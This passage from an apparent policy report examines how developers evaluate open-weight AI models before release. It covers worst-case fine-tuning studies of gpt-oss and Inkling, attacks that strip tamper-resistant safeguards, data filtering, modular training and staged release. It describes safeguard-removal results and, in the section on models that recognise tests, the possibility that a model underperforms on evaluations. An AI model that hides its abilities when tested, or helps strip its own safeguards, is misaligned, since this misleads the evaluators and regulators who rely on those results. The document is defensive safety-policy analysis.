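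### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The fullest public example is the OpenAI study, published in August 2025 alongside gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues observed that developers had mostly estimated harm by counting how often a released model refused unsafe prompts. For their own estimate, they assumed a much more determined attacker who had machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who could collect specialist data. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch.

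The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas tracked by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to change that. They first used reinforcement learning to produce a variant that almost never refused and had lost little general ability. They then trained it further on biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and on cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions. Because the model could cheat on the puzzles by finding solutions online, they blocked sites that carried them.

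For biology, the baselines were three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse. For cybersecurity, the only baseline was the ordinary o3, which rarely refused those tasks anyway.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
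| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside tests with SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

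Biology scores rose substantially with the extra training, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. Neither change helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and the fine-tuned version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. It mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of the software could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

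Wallace and colleagues state that their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model did no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level, so it appeared to be below that level too. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The comparison with open models suggested that release would add little to what people could already download. The decision also took account of threat models and available safeguards.

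One of the study's weaknesses makes releasing gpt-oss look riskier, and another can make it look safer. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated their worst case and made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. The team also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. Attackers cannot download that version and have to trick the hosted one instead. The team treated its unrestricted o3 as an upper limit on what such tricks could achieve, so matching it does not show that releasing gpt-oss adds nothing to what attackers can do.

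The cybersecurity half of the study cannot show whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier for open models, because it included no other open model. The researchers also acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they had not tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Any of these limitations could have led them to underestimate what the model can do.

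In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on every measure but one. In tests that OpenAI ran jointly with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same. The difference between these results is small and does not overturn the conclusion, but the joint result is less reassuring. The joint tests deserve more attention than their place near the end of the biology results suggests, though they are not a fully independent replication.

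### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

A year later, the American company Thinking Machines took a similar approach with two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, but published far less detail. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study.

The internal tests had three parts. One covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, checking what the models knew and whether they could apply it. Another covered ordinary misuse, including by models that operate software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with innocent lookalikes in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The innocent prompts are useful because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones. The company reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models in all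 three parts.

Four organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of Thinking Machines' rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allowed. The company also said that, where safeguards were relevant, the testers did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. That comparison is not very reassuring, because anyone can remove the safeguards from those models too.

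In the fine-tuning study, the company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and cybersecurity tests. It found no new uplift, meaning no extra help for an attacker, and concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model's ease of customisation or its ability to handle images and sound would make harmful skills easier to use. OpenAI's benchmark comparison did not cover such factors.

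The conclusion may well be right, since Inkling was not among the most capable models available. But readers have to take it largely on trust, because the company gives no scores or margins of error and does not name the open models it used for comparison. The variants it describes had learned to comply, but it does not mention training them, as OpenAI did, to be better at biology or hacking, so the study may show only what the model could already do. It also does not say whether the outside testers had those variants. The finding concerns only marginal risk, so it cannot show that the level of danger is acceptable.

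### How rarely developers do this

These two companies are unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026) argues that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. It proposes four practices, labelled PE1 to PE4, to correct this. It also reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The evaluations met all four practices for one family and none for most.

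In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had likewise found no sign in public documents that leading open developers tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta mentioned weapons evaluations of its Llama models without giving methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short section on refusals, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. Some of these developers may have done more than they published, which an outside review would miss. A shared standard can't give credit for unpublished work, because nobody else can check it. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, co-wrote both the RAND paper and the tampering study by Che and colleagues, so the critics' agreement is not entirely independent. The count of 37 families is still the best available measure of how far practice falls short. It means a standard requiring worst-case evaluation would change what most developers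 do.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, and a developer that wants to publish its model has little incentive to do it well. Even testers acting in good faith can choose a poor method. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless questions usually dropped in quality by 10 to 30 percentage points. Another method removed the refusals with almost no loss of quality. A developer that used only the first method would have tested a damaged model and underestimated what the original could do.

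Small changes in training settings can also decide whether a safeguard appears to hold. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common testing framework, *TamperBench*, because earlier studies differed too much in their data, measures and settings to be compared. The framework tries many settings systematically, so developers have less room to stop at a favorable one. The team tested 21 leading open-weight models and found it could modify every one to get past its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

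A safety section that reports only refusal rates is the clearest sign of weak elicitation in a published report. A less clear sign is a claim to have tested the "worst case" without describing the attacker's budget or how many variants the testers tried. A graph of the score against the amount of extra training helps a great deal, because if the score was still rising when training stopped, the true maximum is probably higher. Wallace and colleagues published such a graph for one of their biology tests.

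### Poor baselines

Almost any model can look harmless if testers compare it with the wrong rivals or prepare the rivals differently. Fine-tuning only the new model exaggerates the risk it adds, while giving only the rivals a browser or better tools understates it. A fair comparison gives every model the same treatment, but that multiplies the work, and OpenAI's researchers wrote that they lacked the capacity to do it.

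Baselines also go out of date within months. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis of gpt-oss, so DeepSeek R1 was the only open model in that comparison. On the simulated networks in the same study, every model scored zero without hints. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A developer that relies on last year's finding that open models are poor hackers is therefore using an outdated baseline.

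Readers should look for the name, version and test date of every comparison model, and check whether each had the same tools and training. They cannot check a claim that results were "in line with" other open models if it gives no names or numbers. Overlapping margins of error are another warning, because they mean the test could not tell the models apart. They do not show that the models are equally capable.

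### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test, so its score could understate the risk. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined four families of open models, including gpt-oss, and found that larger models show more signs of recognizing tests. Like the safety gap, this problem is greatest in the largest models, which matter most. A model must recognize a test to deliberately score badly on it, but the paper does not show that these models do so.

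Training a model to succeed at dangerous tasks should partly counter this, because the training directly rewards good performance. Removing refusals may not, because a model can comply with a request and still give a poor answer. Developers that test only a compliant variant should therefore add another check, such as comparing scores on obvious tests with scores on tasks that look like ordinary use.

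Most reports don't mention the problem. Where scores are available, an odd pattern can reveal it. For instance, a model may do well on harmless laboratory questions but much worse on dangerous ones that need the same knowledge, even after it has stopped refusing. Apollo Research checked whether Inkling recognized that it was being tested, but Thinking Machines published only a joint conclusion for all four outside testers, so readers cannot tell what Apollo found.

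### Costs that small developers cannot bear

A developer that adopts OpenAI's assumption of an attacker with a million-dollar budget may have to spend a similar amount to imitate one. Hardware is another obstacle. The Safety Gap Toolkit could not remove the safeguards from the largest Llama model on a machine with eight high-end processors, so the researchers had to write separate software for a compressed version. The European Commission (2026) describes a trade-off in which evaluations that reveal more about risk tend to need more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems. European regulators have to take that burden into account because proportionality is a binding principle of EU law.

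A standard can keep costs down by matching the test to the model. Every developer in scope could reasonably be expected to remove its model's refusals and measure the result, which costs little for all but the largest models. Only developers whose models then scored close to a threshold would have to pay for specialist training and a full set of baselines. The cheap test could miss a model that extra training would push over the threshold, so the score that triggers the expensive test should be well below that threshold.

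When a developer's budget limited its testing, this is often apparent from what it chose to test. The developer may remove the safeguards from only the smallest model in a family and apply the result to the largest, although the work on Llama and Qwen suggests that the larger model would be considerably more dangerous. Or it may test one domain in depth and cover the others with a few public questions. Neither shortcut is dishonest if the developer discloses it, but the evidence supports conclusions only about the models and domains tested.

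## Choosing safeguards that survive modification

If a model scores above the threshold once its safeguards are removed, its developer can withhold it or try to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Developers have a strong incentive to believe the second option works, because it would let them release models they would otherwise have to withhold. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. In their view, tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, can only make harmful fine-tuning more laborious. A standard therefore has to specify how developers measure the work an attacker would need to do.

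### Where a safeguard acts

Developers can put a safeguard in the software around a model, in its weights, or in the data it learns from. In the table, a step is one update of the weights using a small batch of examples.

| Where it acts | Examples | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, account bans | Anyone running the model can leave the filters out; monitoring and bans no longer apply |
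| Weights | Refusal training, unlearning, tamper-resistant training | The safeguard comes with the download, but fine-tuning can remove it, usually within a few hundred steps |
| Training data | Leaving dangerous material out before training starts | The model lacks the knowledge until someone teaches it or supplies it in a prompt |

Publishing filters alongside the weights is still worthwhile, because companies that deploy the model honestly can use them. But the decision to release the model should not depend on the filters.

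### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Models acquire most of their knowledge during pre-training, and developers have found it very hard to remove that knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model never trained on dangerous material would be harder to adapt for harmful use. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a research non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute.

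The filter used a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology that could help a weapon-maker. A simple program searched the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology among the rest. Running the full filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

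The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the most strictly filtered model, they discarded every document that the word list had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. For another model, they used the classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless, so they removed only about 5% of documents from that stage.

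The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

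The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post describes the team's surprise that removing about a tenth of the data did so little damage, and concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. However, the models were small, the team had not trained them to compete with the best of their size, and they had not gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

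The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, an easier test that other safeguards fail, did not restore the biology knowledge. The same test quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

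Filtering does not help when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The researchers point out that someone who can already find the right document may gain little from the model. That is true of a single fact but less clear for a long project that draws on many papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject uses retrieved documents as well as one that has it.

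Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. It may not suit hacking either, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. They also cite OpenAI's study of gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, which suggests that results depend heavily on how the developer filters.

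### Training the weights to resist

Filtering has to happen before the expensive part of training. A method that hardened a finished model would be far more convenient, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) seemed to offer one, called TAR (tampering attack resistance). TAR later held up best in the tests by Che and colleagues.

TAR starts with an ordinary unlearning method, which makes the model's internal activity on dangerous topics look like noise. The developer then rehearses attacks. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, and the developer measures how well the attacked copy handles dangerous text. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In symbols, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

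*a* × (average of *L*₁ over the attacked copies of *θ*) + *b* × *L*₂(*θ*)

where *L*₁ is low when an attacked copy remains maximally uncertain about dangerous text, *L*₂ is low when the original model still handles ordinary text well, and *a* and *b* set the balance between the two. The team ran 750 rounds on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and then tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on it. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in the biology experiment, where guessing would score 25%. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods.

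| Method | General knowledge | Hazardous biology before attack | Hazardous biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

These results looked like a breakthrough, although the model's general knowledge score fell by more than 12 points. A second version, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After tampering, harmful prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

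### How evaluations overstated durability

In December 2024, researchers at Princeton and Google showed that the main result was fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the attacks on TAR with the original team's code, running each attack five times and changing only the order of the training examples. In the original evaluation, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score only to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the undefended model, so an attacker could have succeeded by trying a few more times.

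Small changes to ordinary training settings made the attacks even more reliable. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that one common form of fine-tuning, which needs little compute, largely defeated TAR. It accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, so averaging hid this weakness. The mean barely changed, although a release decision depends on the worst result.

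The critics also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The protected model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%. It often produced gibberish when they asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied more often with harmful requests outside biology.

The most useful finding for a drafter is that a method described as "unlearning" may hide knowledge without removing it, as TAR and RepNoise both did. If a model has really lost some knowledge, training it on unrelated material should not bring the knowledge back. Yet fine-tuning a model protected with TAR on text chosen to exclude the dangerous subject largely restored the hazardous knowledge. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore most of the harmful behaviour.

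Qi and colleagues quote an early claim that TAR could resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites their critique, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but for methods applied after pre-training, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

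### What later work changed

Safeguards added to a finished model have barely improved. Hossain and colleagues, whose testing framework could defeat the protections of every model they tried, also rebuilt seven published defences and applied them to three models of about 8 billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, TAR lowered the average harmfulness of one model's answers after an attack from 0.85 to 0.79, and it had no effect on the other two models. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. In the best case, careful tuning cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods may therefore protect people who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, which is useful even if they do not stop a determined attacker.

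Work on the earlier stages of training has been more encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens did less damage than removing whole documents for the same benefit, and that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to about 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained on filtered text but interleaved updates that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted material, using medical papers as a stand-in for dangerous ones. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on those papers as one trained with filtering alone. The paper appeared only in November 2026 and, after the experience with TAR, a drafter should wait for outsiders to attack the method before relying on that figure.

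Two papers from October 2026 point to limits. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* examined models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Fine-tuning on the protein families removed from the training data restored almost all of the lost ability, although larger models took more computation. Restoring such a model's abilities therefore requires only the missing sequences and enough computing power.

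The other paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), disputes *Deep Ignorance* directly. It argues that removing information from a model does not guarantee that an attacker will need many steps to restore a behaviour. The number of steps also depends on the model's parameterisation, roughly the way its weights express what it computes. By changing the unfiltered model's parameterisation, the researchers reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance with little effort. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once parameterisation is taken into account.

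A developer could raise the step count without removing anything, and an attacker who understood the trick might lower it again. This undermines the count as a measure of how thoroughly a developer has removed something, but it does not refute the finding that filtered models lack the knowledge at release, or that unrelated fine-tuning fails to restore it.

### Modular training

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer that wanted to give vetted laboratories a full model and the public a restricted one would have to pay for two training runs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to produce both models from one training run. The technology company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

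The GRAM method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the model learns only sometimes. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. During training on general text, the developer occasionally switches on a random module so the shared part works well with or without it. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

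Roland and colleagues scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.5 means it performs as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training, and 1 means it matches the finished model. They first tested on children's stories sorted by topic. On topics they kept, GRAM scored 0.95 and models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On one topic they removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models scored 0.65. Scores on removed topics stay well above zero because much of what a model needs to predict a story is general knowledge of language.

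The researchers then tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using a model with 800 million parameters. GRAM again performed nearly as well as filtering, and it produced five versions of the model with the compute needed to train one. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on removed subjects while filtering scored 0.85. This could matter in practice because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

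For open release, a developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, so attackers could not reactivate them. Attackers could still teach the model the subject again. The researchers tested this with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text, which they describe as a limited attacker's budget. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much. The researchers also do not know how the later stages of training would affect the separation.

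Model size is another difficulty, because release thresholds concern what a model can do, and a very large model could still exceed one after a successful removal. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues found that larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, but were still better at it than smaller ones.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic nevertheless mentioned modular training as a possible way to make them safer, and argued that testing before release should determine whether their risks can be reduced. A drafter can accept that position without deciding whether this method will succeed.

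### What a standard can require today

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas. Drafters can use the list to identify requirements that no developer can yet meet. The table pairs each area with a requirement that developers could meet now.

| Area (number of open problems) | Developers could do this now | Nobody can yet do this reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (3) | Report what they filtered, how, and how much they removed | Rule out dangerous abilities that emerge from harmless data |
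| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning (3) | Report how a safeguard performed under attack and what it cost in ordinary ability | Make unlearning withstand sustained fine-tuning; stop a modified model from using dangerous documents in a prompt |
| Tampering evaluations (4) | Test several stated kinds of modification, with repeated attempts | Cover every modification; test thousands of derivative models |
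| Staged deployment (3) | Widen access gradually, starting with a hosted service | Release a large model in partial or encrypted form, securely and at a practical cost |
| Provenance and forensics (3) | Name the parent model and document changes | Track copies that people run in private |

The requirement to report filtering would change practice with little burden on developers. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Without those details, nobody can tell why filtering seemed to work in one model and fail in another. Developers should not have to publish their word lists, because the lists would help people searching for the same material, but they could show them to evaluators in confidence.

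However, a standard should not require developers to filter the pre-training data of every model. Filtering out hacking material could do more harm than good, because the model would also lose defensive skill. It would also be unfair to require filtering from a developer that builds on someone else's weights, because pre-training is already over.

Some requirements that sound modest are impossible to meet. A rule that safeguards must be "robust to fine-tuning" sets no limit on the amount of fine-tuning, so every model would fail it. A rule that developers must "remove" dangerous knowledge encourages claims like those made for TAR, which outsiders can disprove only after publication. Encrypted release, in which users could run a model only with the developer's cooperation, currently works for models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has more than 100 billion.

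### Wording a drafter could defend

Makers of safes faced a similar problem. Qi and colleagues note that a residential safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not promise that nobody can open it. A release standard could follow the same approach:

> Before publishing a model's weights, the developer shall test whether each safeguard its release decision relies on withstands deliberate modification, and shall publish the results. For each safeguard, it shall report the simulated attacker's computing budget, the general type of data and methods used, the number of attempts, the worst result, the point at which the safeguard failed or the test stopped, and the safeguard's effect on the model's ordinary abilities. The developer shall not claim resistance beyond the conditions it tested.

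For a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, the report would describe four fine-tuning runs of up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, and give the computing time as roughly 17 hours on two high-end processors. It would add that the safeguard failed when the attacker also supplied documents in the prompt. It would also have to give the worst result of the four runs, as the clause requires, whereas O'Brien and colleagues plotted the average.

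The clause requires a compute budget as well as a step count because steps vary in size and depend on the method of attack. A common score would make reports easier to compare. *TamperTest* offers one candidate, the tamper resistance integral, which covers the whole fine-tuning run. Until evaluators agree on a score, the compute budget is the figure policymakers can interpret most easily.

Critics can fairly object that this requires too little. A developer could report that its safeguard failed within minutes, publish the weights the same day and still comply fully. Even the best safeguards are cheap to overcome. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. Casper and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier.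 Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but according to the forum post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed grows with model size.

The durability report should determine how much a safeguard counts in the release decision. If the report were the only condition for release, the objection would be decisive. If the standard is set for an attacker with a million dollars, as OpenAI's was for gpt-oss, a safeguard that costs $200 to undo counts for nothing. The developer then has to judge the model by its score with that safeguard removed, and cannot publish it if the score is above the threshold, however candidly the developer reports the weakness. A safeguard counts only if it holds against the assumed attacker, and no published method has yet been shown to do so for a frontier model.

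Setting a minimum today, such as 10,000 steps or a fixed cost, would probably do harm, though some critics would still prefer one because it would give developers a reason to invest in better methods. Developers could advertise passing a low minimum even if the pass meant little, and they might meet a high one as TAR did, with a model that was hard to misuse partly because it had become bad at ordinary tasks. It would be better to set a minimum after independent testers have repeatedly confirmed the same level of resistance in large models.

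When a developer claims that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge, the standard can already require, at a minimum, that the knowledge stay absent after fine-tuning on unrelated material. The models in *Deep Ignorance* passed such a test, while TAR and RepNoise failed. The test takes little compute, and anyone who downloads the weights can repeat it. A developer whose model failed could still publish it if its score without safeguards was low enough, but could not count the knowledge as removed.

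## Releasing in stages and documenting the release

No published safeguard has yet withstood a well-funded attacker who has a frontier model's weights, so a developer has to learn as much as it can about the model before publishing the weights. Staged release means widening access step by step, for example from vetted testers to a public hosted service to downloadable weights. While only the developer has the weights, it can watch what people do with the model and change its plans.

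### GPT-2 and the origin of the practice

The practice began with GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because it feared malicious uses, and was releasing a much smaller one instead. That first version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the pauses gave it time to analyse risks and benefits before each larger version.

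Outside researchers did much of the analysis. A Cornell team asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the largest. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to generate propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and others. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the small rise in credibility between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the largest.

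OpenAI published the full model even though its own detector caught only about 95% of the model's text. In August, it had estimated that a useful detection system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. It had also said then that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plans, without specifying how serious they would have to be.

Many academics thought the exercise unnecessary. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from language researchers, some of whom considered the model nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Zhang (2019) argued more carefully in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He accepted that society must restrict access to sufficiently destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but thought that deceptive ones, such as Photoshop,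 lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. He also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be useful to malicious users.

Withholding GPT-2 also did not stop others from reproducing it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues then published the weights of their own full-size copy in *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released the original.

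The critics were probably right about GPT-2, but Zhang's argument doesn't apply to a model that can break into computers, because public awareness does not repair a vulnerable server. Staged release has also changed. OpenAI published the weights of successively larger models, so it could observe fully open use, though only of weaker versions. Developers now usually widen access to a single model before publishing its weights. This lets them study the model they will release, but only under conditions that end once the weights are public.

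### From vetted testers to public weights

The table lists the main release options in order of openness.

| Release option | What the developer can learn | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Whether specialists find dangerous abilities or serious flaws | Who has access, for how long and on what terms |
| Hosted access | How ordinary users behave, and which filters fail | Filters, logs, accounts and withdrawal of the model |
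| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do, and how easily its refusals disappear | The same, and which training jobs to run |
| Gated download | Who wants the weights, and what approved users report after studying them | Who receives a copy directly, and the contract they sign |
| Public weights | What users choose to report, and which derivatives appear on hosting platforms | Licence terms and newer versions |

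Hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar option, lets users supply their own data and training methods while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines, which runs such a service called Tinker, argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness. It accepts that fine-tuning lets people do more harm than hosted access alone, but the provider can still monitor them and cut them off. Its claim overstates the benefits for users who need to keep sensitive data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

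The order in the table is also a simplification, because access varies in depth as well as breadth. A developer might let five safety researchers inspect a model's internal activity while a million customers can only send it prompts. A standard should therefore record how many people have access to a model and what they can do with it.

A hosted stage reveals less about determined attackers than about other users, because someone planning a serious crime has little reason to use a monitored service if the weights will be available in a fortnight. A trial can also miss rare incidents among ordinary users. If 1,000 users cause no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 1,200 incidents among 400,000 similar users. The decision to publish weights therefore has to rest mainly on the worst-case test, with hosted use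 as a supplement.

### Thinking Machines' staged plan

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), Thinking Machines explains the purpose of each kind of early access. Defenders get hosted access first so that they can find weaknesses and patch their systems. This follows the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Vetted defenders also get fine-tuning access to build protective tools. The company notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

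Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals. The general public then gets monitored access, which lets the developer look for patterns of misuse that might grow once the controls are gone. At each stage, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. The sequence doesn't have to end in open weights, but a model held back today may become safe to publish later if defences improve.

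Thinking Machines describes the plan as "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". It has not settled what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what should pause progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promises a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions. These gaps mattered little for Inkling, which the company judged to add no material risk beyond existing open models, but they would matter much more for a model near the frontier, where two careful developers could follow the same plan and reach opposite decisions.

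An earlier proposal has the same weakness. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI*, which Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, posted in June 2025, recommends that developers planning an open release begin with closed or structured access. Under the profile, they should publish the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm, and once they have sufficient confidence in their risk management. It also recommends the longest and deepest evaluation for the largest models. This is a sensible default, but developers who want to release quickly can decide for themselves what counts as "sufficient".

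### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get access first. The weights would follow in about two weeks, once Z.AI had completed its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Customers could already use the model through Z.AI's programming interface and coding subscriptions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

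The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, states that the announced date had passed by then, but 28 August was exactly two weeks after the announcement. Another developer, Unsloth, had compressed copies available the same day.

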